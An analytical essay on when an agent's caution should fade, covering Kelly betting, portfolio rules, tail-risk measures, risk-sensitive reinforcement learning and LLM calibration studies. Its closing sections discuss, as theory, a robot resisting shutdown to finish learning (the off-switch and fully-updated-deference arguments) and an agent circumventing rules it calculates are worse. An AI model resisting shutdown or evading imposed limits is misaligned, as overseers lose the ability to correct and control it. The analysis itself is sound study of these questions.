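An agent's caution can change for two reasons. The agent may receive new information, such as a wind gauge reading, that changes its forecasts. Or it may relabel some of its aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic while its forecasts stay the same, as seismologists did at sites without local recordings. Some rules for setting caution respond to both, and others only to new information.

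### Kelly betting

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before they become public, but some of the results it carries are wrong. The gambler can bet at even odds, so a winning bet earns as much as the stake. Betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but a single wrong message then ruins the gambler. If each bet has a 60% chance of winning, a gambler using this strategy has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having any money left after 20 bets.

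Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth. After W wins and L losses,

wealth = starting wealth × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

If p is the chance of winning each bet, wealth grows in the long run at a rate of

G(f) = p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f)

bits per bet, where one bit is a doubling. The rate is highest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives

f = 2p − 1

G = 1 − H(p)

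Here H(p) is the entropy of an outcome with probability p. Less noise therefore means faster growth, and the stake on a fair coin is zero.

The ferry passenger, whose forecasts of a sailing are 60% without the wind gauge and 95% or 25% with it, would bet as follows:

| Gauge reading | Share of days | Bet on | Stake | Chance of losing | Growth (bits per bet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | sailing | 20% | 40% | 0.029 |
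| Calm | half | sailing | 90% | 5% | 0.714 |
| Windy | half | cancellation | 50% | 25% | 0.189 |
| Average with the gauge | all | – | 70% | 15% | 0.451 |

The passenger's money takes about 34 bets to double without the gauge and just over two with it. The gauge raises the money's growth rate by 0.422 bits per bet, which is exactly the mutual information between the gauge and the sailing. Kelly proved that this equality holds for any odds, as long as the bookmaker takes no cut. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) derives the same result and treats it as the financial value of side information.

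Losses become rarer but larger. The passenger loses on 15% of days instead of 40%, but the average loss is 57% of current wealth instead of 20%. A loss on a calm day is 90% of current wealth, and the passenger would need four calm-day wins to recover from it.

If the bookmaker does take a cut, less noise can turn a refusal into a large bet. With a payout of b dollars per dollar staked, the best fraction of one's money to stake is (bp − (1 − p))/b, or nothing if that is negative. If b is 0.6, the passenger without a gauge refuses to bet on either outcome, while the passenger with one stakes 87% on calm days and 33% on windy ones.

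However, less noise doesn't always raise the average stake. The ferry on the sheltered route, for example, sails on 90% of days. Without the tide table, a Kelly bettor at even odds stakes 80% of its bankroll every day. With the table, it stakes everything on the 80% of days when the ferry is certain to sail and nothing on the days when the chance is 50%. The average entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.2 bits, but the average stake is still 80%, because the stake, 2p − 1, rises in a straight line with p, and new information doesn't change the average of p. The average stake rises only if the information sometimes makes the agent switch sides, as the wind gauge does.

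Kelly also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, however noisy the outcome. Better forecasts would change which side he backs and how much he wins, but not how much he stakes. Less noise therefore makes an agent less cautious only if the agent dislikes variation or its losses reduce what it can bet later.

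Relabelling uncertainty as noise or ignorance doesn't change a Kelly stake. If the agent is unsure of the true p, its expected growth from the next bet depends only on its average estimate of p. It would stake nothing at even odds on any of the three coins in the first section, whether its uncertainty came from noise or from ignorance. *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) extends the rule to gamblers who learn the unknown probabilities as they bet. Their stakes follow their current average estimate.

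### Mean-variance choice

Investors often choose between a safe asset and a risky one by weighing the expected return against the variance. Jacquier and Polson (2012), in *Asset Allocation in Finance*, derive the best share of wealth to put in the risky asset:

w = (E[R] − r) / (λ Var[R])

Here R is the return on the risky asset, r is the return on the safe one, and λ is the investor's risk aversion. The numerator is the expected excess return. If it stays the same and the standard deviation falls by 40%, the variance falls to 0.6², or 36%, of its old value, and the position becomes about 2.8 (1/0.36) times as large.

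Jacquier and Polson give an example in which American shares have an expected excess return of 5.7% a year and a standard deviation of 16%. An investor with λ = 3 puts 74% of their wealth in shares. If the investor could predict enough of the variation to cut the standard deviation to 9.6%, the allocation would rise to 206%, and they would have to borrow more than their whole wealth. Because the position grows faster than the noise shrinks, the yearly standard deviation of the investor's wealth would rise from about 12% to 20%.

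New information usually changes the expected return too, and the formula can then give absurdly large stakes. For the ferry at even odds and λ = 1, it gives a stake of 21% without the gauge, close to the Kelly stake of 20%. With the gauge, it gives 474% on calm days. The formula is an approximation for small risks, and unlike Kelly's rule, it doesn't rule out stakes that could bankrupt the agent.

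The formula contains only the total variance, so relabelling doesn't change the position for a single period. Over many periods it can, for the same reason that repeatable shaking and independent scatter give different risks over 50 earthquakes. Random variation partly averages out from year to year, but if an investor has overestimated the average return, the error recurs every year. For an investor who plans H years ahead and has estimated the average from T years of data, Jacquier and Polson give

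w = (E[R] − r) / (σ² [λ(1 + H/T) − H/T])

where σ² is the yearly variance from noise. With 60 years of data, not knowing the average adds less than 2% to the variance of next year's return. Yet over a 30-year horizon it cuts the position of the investor with λ = 3 from 74% to 56%. If λ = 1, the terms in H/T cancel out and the position doesn't change. This is the case that corresponds to Kelly's rule.

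Ignorance can also make an investor bolder. Jacquier and Polson describe risk-averse investors who learn the chance of success as they go. They will put a little money into a bet whose odds currently look unfavourable, because they may discover that the odds are better than they thought. If the uncertainty were pure noise, they would not have this reason to bet, because betting would teach them nothing about the odds.

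Some people dislike uncertainty about the probabilities themselves more than they dislike known risks, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2012), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, add a term for it:

w = (E[R] − r) / (λ Var[R] + θ Var(E[R | model]))

The last variance measures how much the expected return differs between the models that the investor finds plausible, and θ is the extra dislike of that kind of uncertainty. Under this rule, relabelling noise as uncertainty about the average return changes the investor's choice even for one period. With an expected excess return of 5%, a standard deviation of 20%, λ = 2 and θ = 6, an investor who treats all the variance as noise puts 62.5% of their wealth in the risky asset. If they come to regard half of the same variance as uncertainty about the average return, the share drops to 25%. If they then learn that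 the average is exactly what they expected, only the noise remains and the share rises to 125%. The variance counted as noise fell only at the first step, when the investor became more cautious, and they took more risk only after learning the average.

### Tail-risk rules

Many institutions care more about disasters than about ordinary variation. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst share α of cases, such as the worst tenth when α = 10%. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to choose investments that minimise CVaR. The older measure, value at risk, gives only the threshold at which the worst cases begin. The seismic design levels in an earlier section are thresholds of this kind.

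If results follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ,

CVaR = μ − kσ

where k is about 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. The margin kσ shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation. Consider a project with an average profit of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $60,000. In the worst tenth of cases it loses about $5,000 on average, so a firm that insists on at least breaking even there will reject it. If better forecasts cut the standard deviation by 40%, the average in the worst tenth becomes a profit of about $37,000, and the firm accepts.

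Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, write the same margin with the two kinds of uncertainty shown separately:

margin = k √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

Here σ_E is the epistemic standard deviation and σ_A is the aleatoric one. The agent's margin depends only on the sum of their squares, so relabelling uncertainty from one kind to the other doesn't change the margin. For example, an agent with σ_E = 0 and σ_A = 20 keeps the same margin as one with σ_E = 16 and σ_A = 12.

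With yes-or-no outcomes, a tail-risk rule can abruptly stop restraining an agent once the chance of ruin is small enough. Suppose the ferry passenger's average loss in the worst tenth of cases must not exceed 20% of wealth. Without the gauge, the passenger loses 40% of bets, so every case in the worst tenth is a loss and the stake can't exceed 20%. With the gauge, the limit is the same on windy days, even though there is less noise. But on calm days the chance of losing is only 5%, so half of the worst tenth are wins, which cancel out the losses, and the rule lets the passenger stake everything.

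### Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Designers can make it cautious by adding a penalty for risk. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) tested a penalty on variance in a simulated world with a puddle where rewards vary widely. An agent trained only to maximize its average reward went through the puddle. Agents trained with the penalty went around it, and the variance of their total reward was 40–50% lower, with about the same average. If those agents could predict the rewards in the puddle, they would have less reason to avoid it.

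Rigter and colleagues apply a single penalty to both kinds of uncertainty. Their agent learns only from a fixed set of past data. It trains an ensemble of models of its environment, uses them all to simulate the results of its actions, and gives extra weight to bad results. This leads it to avoid actions with noisy results as well as actions for which its models' predictions differ. In one test, the agent had to exchange 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the rate fluctuated at random. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, it averaged 64 in the worst tenth of runs, compared with 31 for a version without the penalty, but its average over all runs was lower (79 compared with 100). A version with only one model, which could respond only to noise, scored almost as well as the full version in the worst tenth of runs (61), so noise was apparently the main risk in this task. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive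 Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also treats the two kinds of uncertainty jointly.

Other designers penalise the two kinds separately. Depeweg and colleagues, whose term "noise aversion" appears in the first section, train their agent to minimise

expected cost + Σ √(b² U_t + g² A_t)

where the sum runs over time steps. U_t is the epistemic part of the variance of the cost at step t, A_t is the aleatoric part, and b and g are the weights that the designer gives them. If b = g, only the total matters.

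The best weights depended on the task. In a simulated industrial plant, the agent did best with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty and none on noise. In a wind-turbine simulator, it did best with a large weight on noise (g = 7.5). Depeweg and colleagues explain that conditions there are noisy when turbulence strongly affects the cost.

With unequal weights, relabelling alone can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent must choose between a route with a certain cost of 32 and one with an expected cost of 20 and a variance of 25. At first, the agent counts all the variance as noise. It then adopts a richer model and counts 16 of the 25 as epistemic, without having learned anything about the route. Finally it collects data that resolve the epistemic part, and the expected cost turns out to be 20 after all. The table shows the uncertain route's expected cost plus penalty at each stage:

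| Weights | All noise | After relabelling | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (b = 2, g = 2) | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Averse mainly to noise (b = 1, g = 3) | 35 | 29.8 | 29 |
| Averse mainly to ignorance (b = 3, g = 1) | 25 | 32.4 | 23 |

The agent with equal weights always takes the uncertain route. The agent averse mainly to noise avoids it at first and takes it after relabelling, before it has learned anything. The agent averse mainly to ignorance takes the route at first, avoids it after relabelling, and takes it again after learning. A designer who saw only the noise estimate fall from 25 to 9 couldn't tell which way the agent's behaviour would change.

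Several recent methods penalise only epistemic uncertainty. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies its risk measure to the range of models that are plausible given the data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ensemble's disagreement to build a set of plausible values for each action, and chooses actions that are robust to this uncertainty. Noise itself doesn't make these agents cautious, so a fall in noise doesn't make them less cautious. Relabelling noise as ignorance makes them more cautious until they collect the missing data. Wang and Zhou (2025) proved in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent using such a method tends to underestimate the value of its options, and that this pessimism fades as data accumulate.

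These rules depend on the quality of their estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, trained agents to decide how long buses should wait at stops, a task with random traffic and passenger arrivals. Ten networks estimated the value of each action. Using the lowest of the ten estimates as a training target, a common form of caution, made the agents far too pessimistic. Using the average instead removed nearly all of this bias and improved the results in all three training runs. Another term, based on the size of the networks' weights and originally meant to account for noise, made the results worse in every run. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their experiments don't identify aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although that distinction inspired the design.

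An agent can also respond to uncertainty by asking for help. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent that estimates noise from the spread of its worse predicted results and ignorance from disagreement within an ensemble. The agent uses both estimates to decide when to ask an expert. If its noise estimate falls, it may ask less often, even if its average driving decisions stay the same.

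The rules in this section respond to the two events as follows:

| Rule | What it depends on | Does relabelling alone change it? | Does new information change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stake on the best expected return | Expected return | No | Only which side the agent backs |
| Kelly betting | Overall probability and the odds | No | Yes, though the average stake may stay the same |
| Mean-variance choice, one period | Expected return and total variance | No | Yes |
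| Long-horizon investing | The same, plus uncertainty about the average return | Yes, unless λ = 1 | Yes |
| Mean-variance choice with ambiguity aversion | The same, with an extra penalty on that uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional value at risk | Worst share of the overall forecast | No | Yes, if it changes the worst cases |
| Separate penalties for noise and ignorance | Expected cost and both parts of the variance | Yes, unless the weights are equal | Yes |
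| Penalty on ignorance only | Expected result and disagreement between plausible models | Yes | Yes, if it reduces ignorance or changes the expected result |

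## When caution fades and when it lasts

A smaller safety margin doesn't by itself make an agent less safe. Suppose the ferry passenger gets a wind gauge and bets on whichever outcome the reading makes more likely, but still stakes only 20% of current wealth each day. The passenger's money grows by 0.175 bits per bet, compared with 0.451 under Kelly's rule. The 20% stake suited forecasts that were wrong on 40% of days, but the new forecasts are wrong on only 15%. To show that fading caution is dangerous, one has to show that the remaining margin is too small.

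### When the agent needs less margin

Forecasting bots are a real case in which caution should fade. By summer 2026, the best bots had nearly caught up with professional forecasters, so anyone acting on these bots' forecasts had less reason to hedge than a year earlier. But Wilson also reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question. Users of an average bot should therefore hedge much more than users of the best ones.

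A margin may also have guarded against hazards other than noise. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay on AI alignment, compares AI developers to engineers who must build an ocean-going cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The engineers have to allow for salt, wear and crew mistakes as well as storms.

Suppose the engineers consider only the waves, whose load has a standard deviation of 10 units, and add a margin of 23.3 units so that the ship should fail in only 1% of storms. Wear and mistakes, which they left out, add an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The real chance of failure is then about 1.5%, because the large margin for waves covers most of the omitted error. Better forecasts then cut the standard deviation of the wave load to 3, and the engineers reduce the margin to 7. The chance of failure rises to about 8%, although the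 new forecasts are correct.

A wrongly specified goal is a hazard of this kind. An owner might tell a machine to maximise a fund's growth but forget to exclude companies the owner considers unethical. The machine might put 20% of the fund into one such company while returns are noisy, and 90% once its forecasts improve. The noise limited the damage only by accident, and it would not have limited it at all if the company's profits had been certain from the start.

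### When the finer forecast is wrong

The previous section assumed that the agent's new forecasts were correct. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula for what happens when they aren't. Let p be the agent's stated probability, t the true one and q the one implied by the bookmaker's odds. If the bookmaker takes no cut and the agent follows Kelly's rule, its wealth grows at a rate of

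growth = D(t, q) − D(t, p)

where D(a, b) is the extra log loss from stating b when a is true:

D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The agent makes money only if its forecast is closer to the truth than the bookmaker's, as measured by D.

Suppose the gauge shows calm and the passenger states a 0.95 chance of sailing, but the true chance is 0.75. At even odds, q is 0.5, so the first term is 0.189 bits and the second is 0.325. The passenger, who stakes 90% of their wealth, therefore loses 0.136 bits per bet, which halves that wealth about every seven bets. The correct stake of 50% would gain 0.189 bits per bet and double their wealth about every five bets.

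| Stated chance of sailing | Stake | Growth if the true chance is 0.75 (bits per bet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.065 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.117 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.189 |
| 0.92 | 84% | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 90% | −0.136 |

A passenger who states a probability 20 points too low still makes a profit, but one who states it 20 points too high moves towards ruin. A passenger who distrusted the new gauge and kept to the old forecast of 0.60 would also do better than one who trusted the gauge too much.

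Grady and colleagues tested whether AI models can bet profitably. Five models built their own prediction programs and bet through a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season, five times each. All five lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The best model, GPT-5.4, lost 8% on average, and three went bankrupt at least once. The bookmakers' cut of about 5% made the task harder, but the models' forecasts were also less accurate than the odds. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

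### How well current models judge themselves

Overconfidence can be extreme on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10%. The average squared error of its estimates was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

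The model's ranking of the problems was more useful. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. Someone with this record could scale down the model's confidence and still use it to choose where to start.

The experiment probably overstates the model's general overconfidence, because the model picked the problems itself. By picking those that looked most solvable, it tended to pick problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. But an agent that chooses its own bets selects them in the same way, so its errors may be worst on the bets it makes.

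Not all current models are overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident, and 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers were wrong at a stated confidence of 80% or more. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon were 3.1% and 3.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time.

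Greater capability seems to improve calibration, but not reliably. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. The two best-calibrated models had an average squared error of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Five models did worse than if they had guessed at random and reported 25% confidence each time, and the worst was one of Google's more recent models at the time.

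*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports no improvement between successive Claude versions on prediction-market questions. The squared error of Claude Opus rose slightly, from 0.183 for version 4.1 to 0.192 for version 4.6. The models couldn't search for information, so this test is weak evidence about the best forecasting bots, which can.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not solve the problem either. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains, it tracked only how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that always makes the same mistake will therefore be confident in it. This especially matters for the argument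 about capability because an agent with new sensors or tasks will often be outside the domain in which its developers checked its confidence.

### Harder tasks

A more capable agent may also take on harder tasks, in which case the noise it faces needn't fall. If an agent completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. If its error rate per step then falls from 1% to 0.1% and its owners give it 1,000-step tasks, it still succeeds about 37% of the time, so the outcome of the whole task is as uncertain as before even though each step is less uncertain.

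Similarly, people sometimes take more risks when safety improves, which psychologists call risk compensation. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks. In a later experiment in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply than taxis without them and had about as many accidents. But compensation is often partial. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt use in the United States reduced deaths, and they saw little sign that drivers became more reckless.

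These findings apply only partly to machines. Drivers can trade extra safety for speed, but a machine with a fixed task and no reward for speed has no reason to. Some decision rules do produce compensation, though. When noise fell by 40%, the mean-variance investor in the previous section borrowed so much that their wealth varied more than before. The people who deploy a machine can also compensate by giving it longer tasks, and commercial pressure makes this likely.

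If noise stays high, caution based on noise should stay high too. But the agent acts on its own estimate of the noise, and models tend to underestimate difficulty most on hard tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to give the chance that the guess was close. When a guess had to fall within one year, the models gave an average chance of 34%, but the true chance, based on official life tables, was under 10%. On easier versions, they tended to be underconfident. This pattern was much weaker in the five models designed for step-by-step reasoning, so better models may partly correct it.

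Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a simple chart-reading quiz, the model's average confidence was 98% and its accuracy was 97%. On questions that required combining financial documents, its confidence was still about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. It correctly answered every question that required two linked look-ups, but only two-thirds of those that required five. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, so harder tasks don't always cause overconfidence.

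### Deference that ends with learning

AI safety researchers had earlier tried to base caution on a machine's ignorance of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person veto it. The paper shows that the robot has reason to allow the veto if it is unsure what the person wants and the person is reasonably rational.

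In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will refuse whenever the value is negative, which happens 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases the value averages 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18.

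Suppose Rob learns that the value is exactly 20. If Alice always answers correctly, asking and acting are both worth 20, so Rob no longer has a reason to ask. If Alice gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking was worth 15.4 when Rob was uncertain, which was still more than acting. Once Rob knows the value, asking is worth 18 and acting is worth 20, so Rob does better by acting without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that if the person can make mistakes, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. Too much uncertainty is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that asks about everything is of little use.

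Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that once a robot has learned all it can about people's values by observing them, it expects to do better by acting on its own conclusions than by deferring. A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off while it is still learning, so that it can finish and act on the result.

Some researchers reply that the loss of deference is harmless if the robot has learned people's values correctly. They think the danger is that the robot never considered the true values as a possibility, so more observation makes it confident in the wrong ones. The fading of caution is warranted only in the first case.

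Noise doesn't give a robot a reason to defer, even though, unlike ignorance, it remains after more data of the same kind. Suppose the hotel is worth 60 or −40 to Alice depending on a fair coin toss that nobody can foresee. Alice knows no more than Rob, and she approves the booking because its average value is 10. Asking her is therefore worth exactly as much as acting. Arbital similarly argues that if no observation could resolve a robot's uncertainty over values, the robot averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had a single fixed goal.

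Noise can still make a risk-averse agent stake less, which is a different kind of caution from deference. This caution can also fade as the agent becomes more capable. Permanent sources of noise, such as quantum measurement, preserve it only for decisions that depend on them.

### Caution that doesn't depend on estimated noise

Designers can instead make an agent cautious with a rule that doesn't use an estimate of noise. The table compares three such rules with Kelly's for the ferry passenger on a calm day, when the gauge-based forecast is 0.95. Growth rates are in bits per bet at even odds.

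| Rule | Stake without the gauge | Stake on a calm day | Growth if 0.95 is correct | Growth if the truth is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly stake | 20% | 90% | 0.714 | −0.136 |
| Half the Kelly stake | 10% | 45% | 0.466 | 0.186 |
| Worst case over two models | 20% | 20% | 0.234 | 0.117 |
| Forecasts capped at 0.80 | 20% | 60% | 0.578 | 0.178 |

**Fixed risk aversion.** A simple way to add risk aversion is to stake half of what Kelly's rule recommends. Grady and colleagues note that the professional gambler Bill Benter used a fraction of the Kelly stake to protect against errors in his estimates. Here, halving the stake turns a loss of 0.136 bits per bet into a gain of 0.186. If the forecast is correct, it reduces growth by 0.248 bits per bet compared with the full stake. The agent's attitude to risk stays constant, but the amount it stakes still depends on its forecast. When the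 gauge arrives, the half-Kelly stake rises from 10% to 45%, by the same factor as the full one.

**Worst-case choice over a fixed set of models.** Suppose the passenger always considers two models: one in which the gauge is reliable and one in which its reading means nothing. On calm days, the first gives a 95% chance of sailing and the second gives 60%. The passenger chooses the stake that does best under the less favourable model, which is 20%, the same as before the gauge arrived. On windy days, the chances are 25% and 60%, which favour opposite bets, so the passenger doesn't bet and is more cautious than before the gauge arrived.

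This caution lasts only if the set of models stays fixed. If the passenger drops the second model after a hundred accurate readings, the stake rises to 90%. If the passenger keeps it, they continue to act on a possibility that the evidence has almost ruled out, and give up 0.480 bits per bet on calm days. The set also protects only against errors that someone thought to include. Neither model covers the possibility that the bookmaker disappears with the money, for example. But if designers include every conceivable danger, the agent may never act.

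**Hard limits on action.** A limit can apply to an agent's forecasts or directly to its actions. Capping forecasts at 0.80 leaves the passenger 0.136 bits per bet worse off if 0.95 is correct, but prevents the loss if the truth is 0.75. Forecasting contests offer some evidence for such caps. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in a survey from autumn 2025, fixed upper and lower limits on predictions distinguished the more successful of the winning bots better than any other feature, with a correlation of 0.48. The limits may not have caused the success, since better designers may have been more likely to use them.

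A cap on actions has to define what counts as one action. If the passenger may stake up to 20% of their money on each ferry, they can bet all of it on five ferries, and a single storm could cancel them all. A cap on the total stake avoids this problem, but many harms are harder to add up than money. An agent that has to predict which of its actions would cause serious harm still relies on its own model to apply the cap.

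The agent may also have reason to get around the limit. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that an agent that fully trusts its own reasoning will see no point in following a rule when it calculates that breaking the rule would work out better. For the rule to last, the agent must keep some doubt about its own reasoning, however much it learns. The essay says this lasting doubt is easy to build into a toy model but would be very hard to achieve in a realistic general-purpose system.

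A limit enforced from outside doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. In one of Grady and colleagues' simulated seasons, the model Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for limiting its stakes, but its betting program never used the function. The model ended up accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on a single match. A maximum stake built into the betting platform would have blocked that bet. It would also have blocked good bets of the same size, so the platform's owners would face pressure to raise the limit as the agent's record improved.
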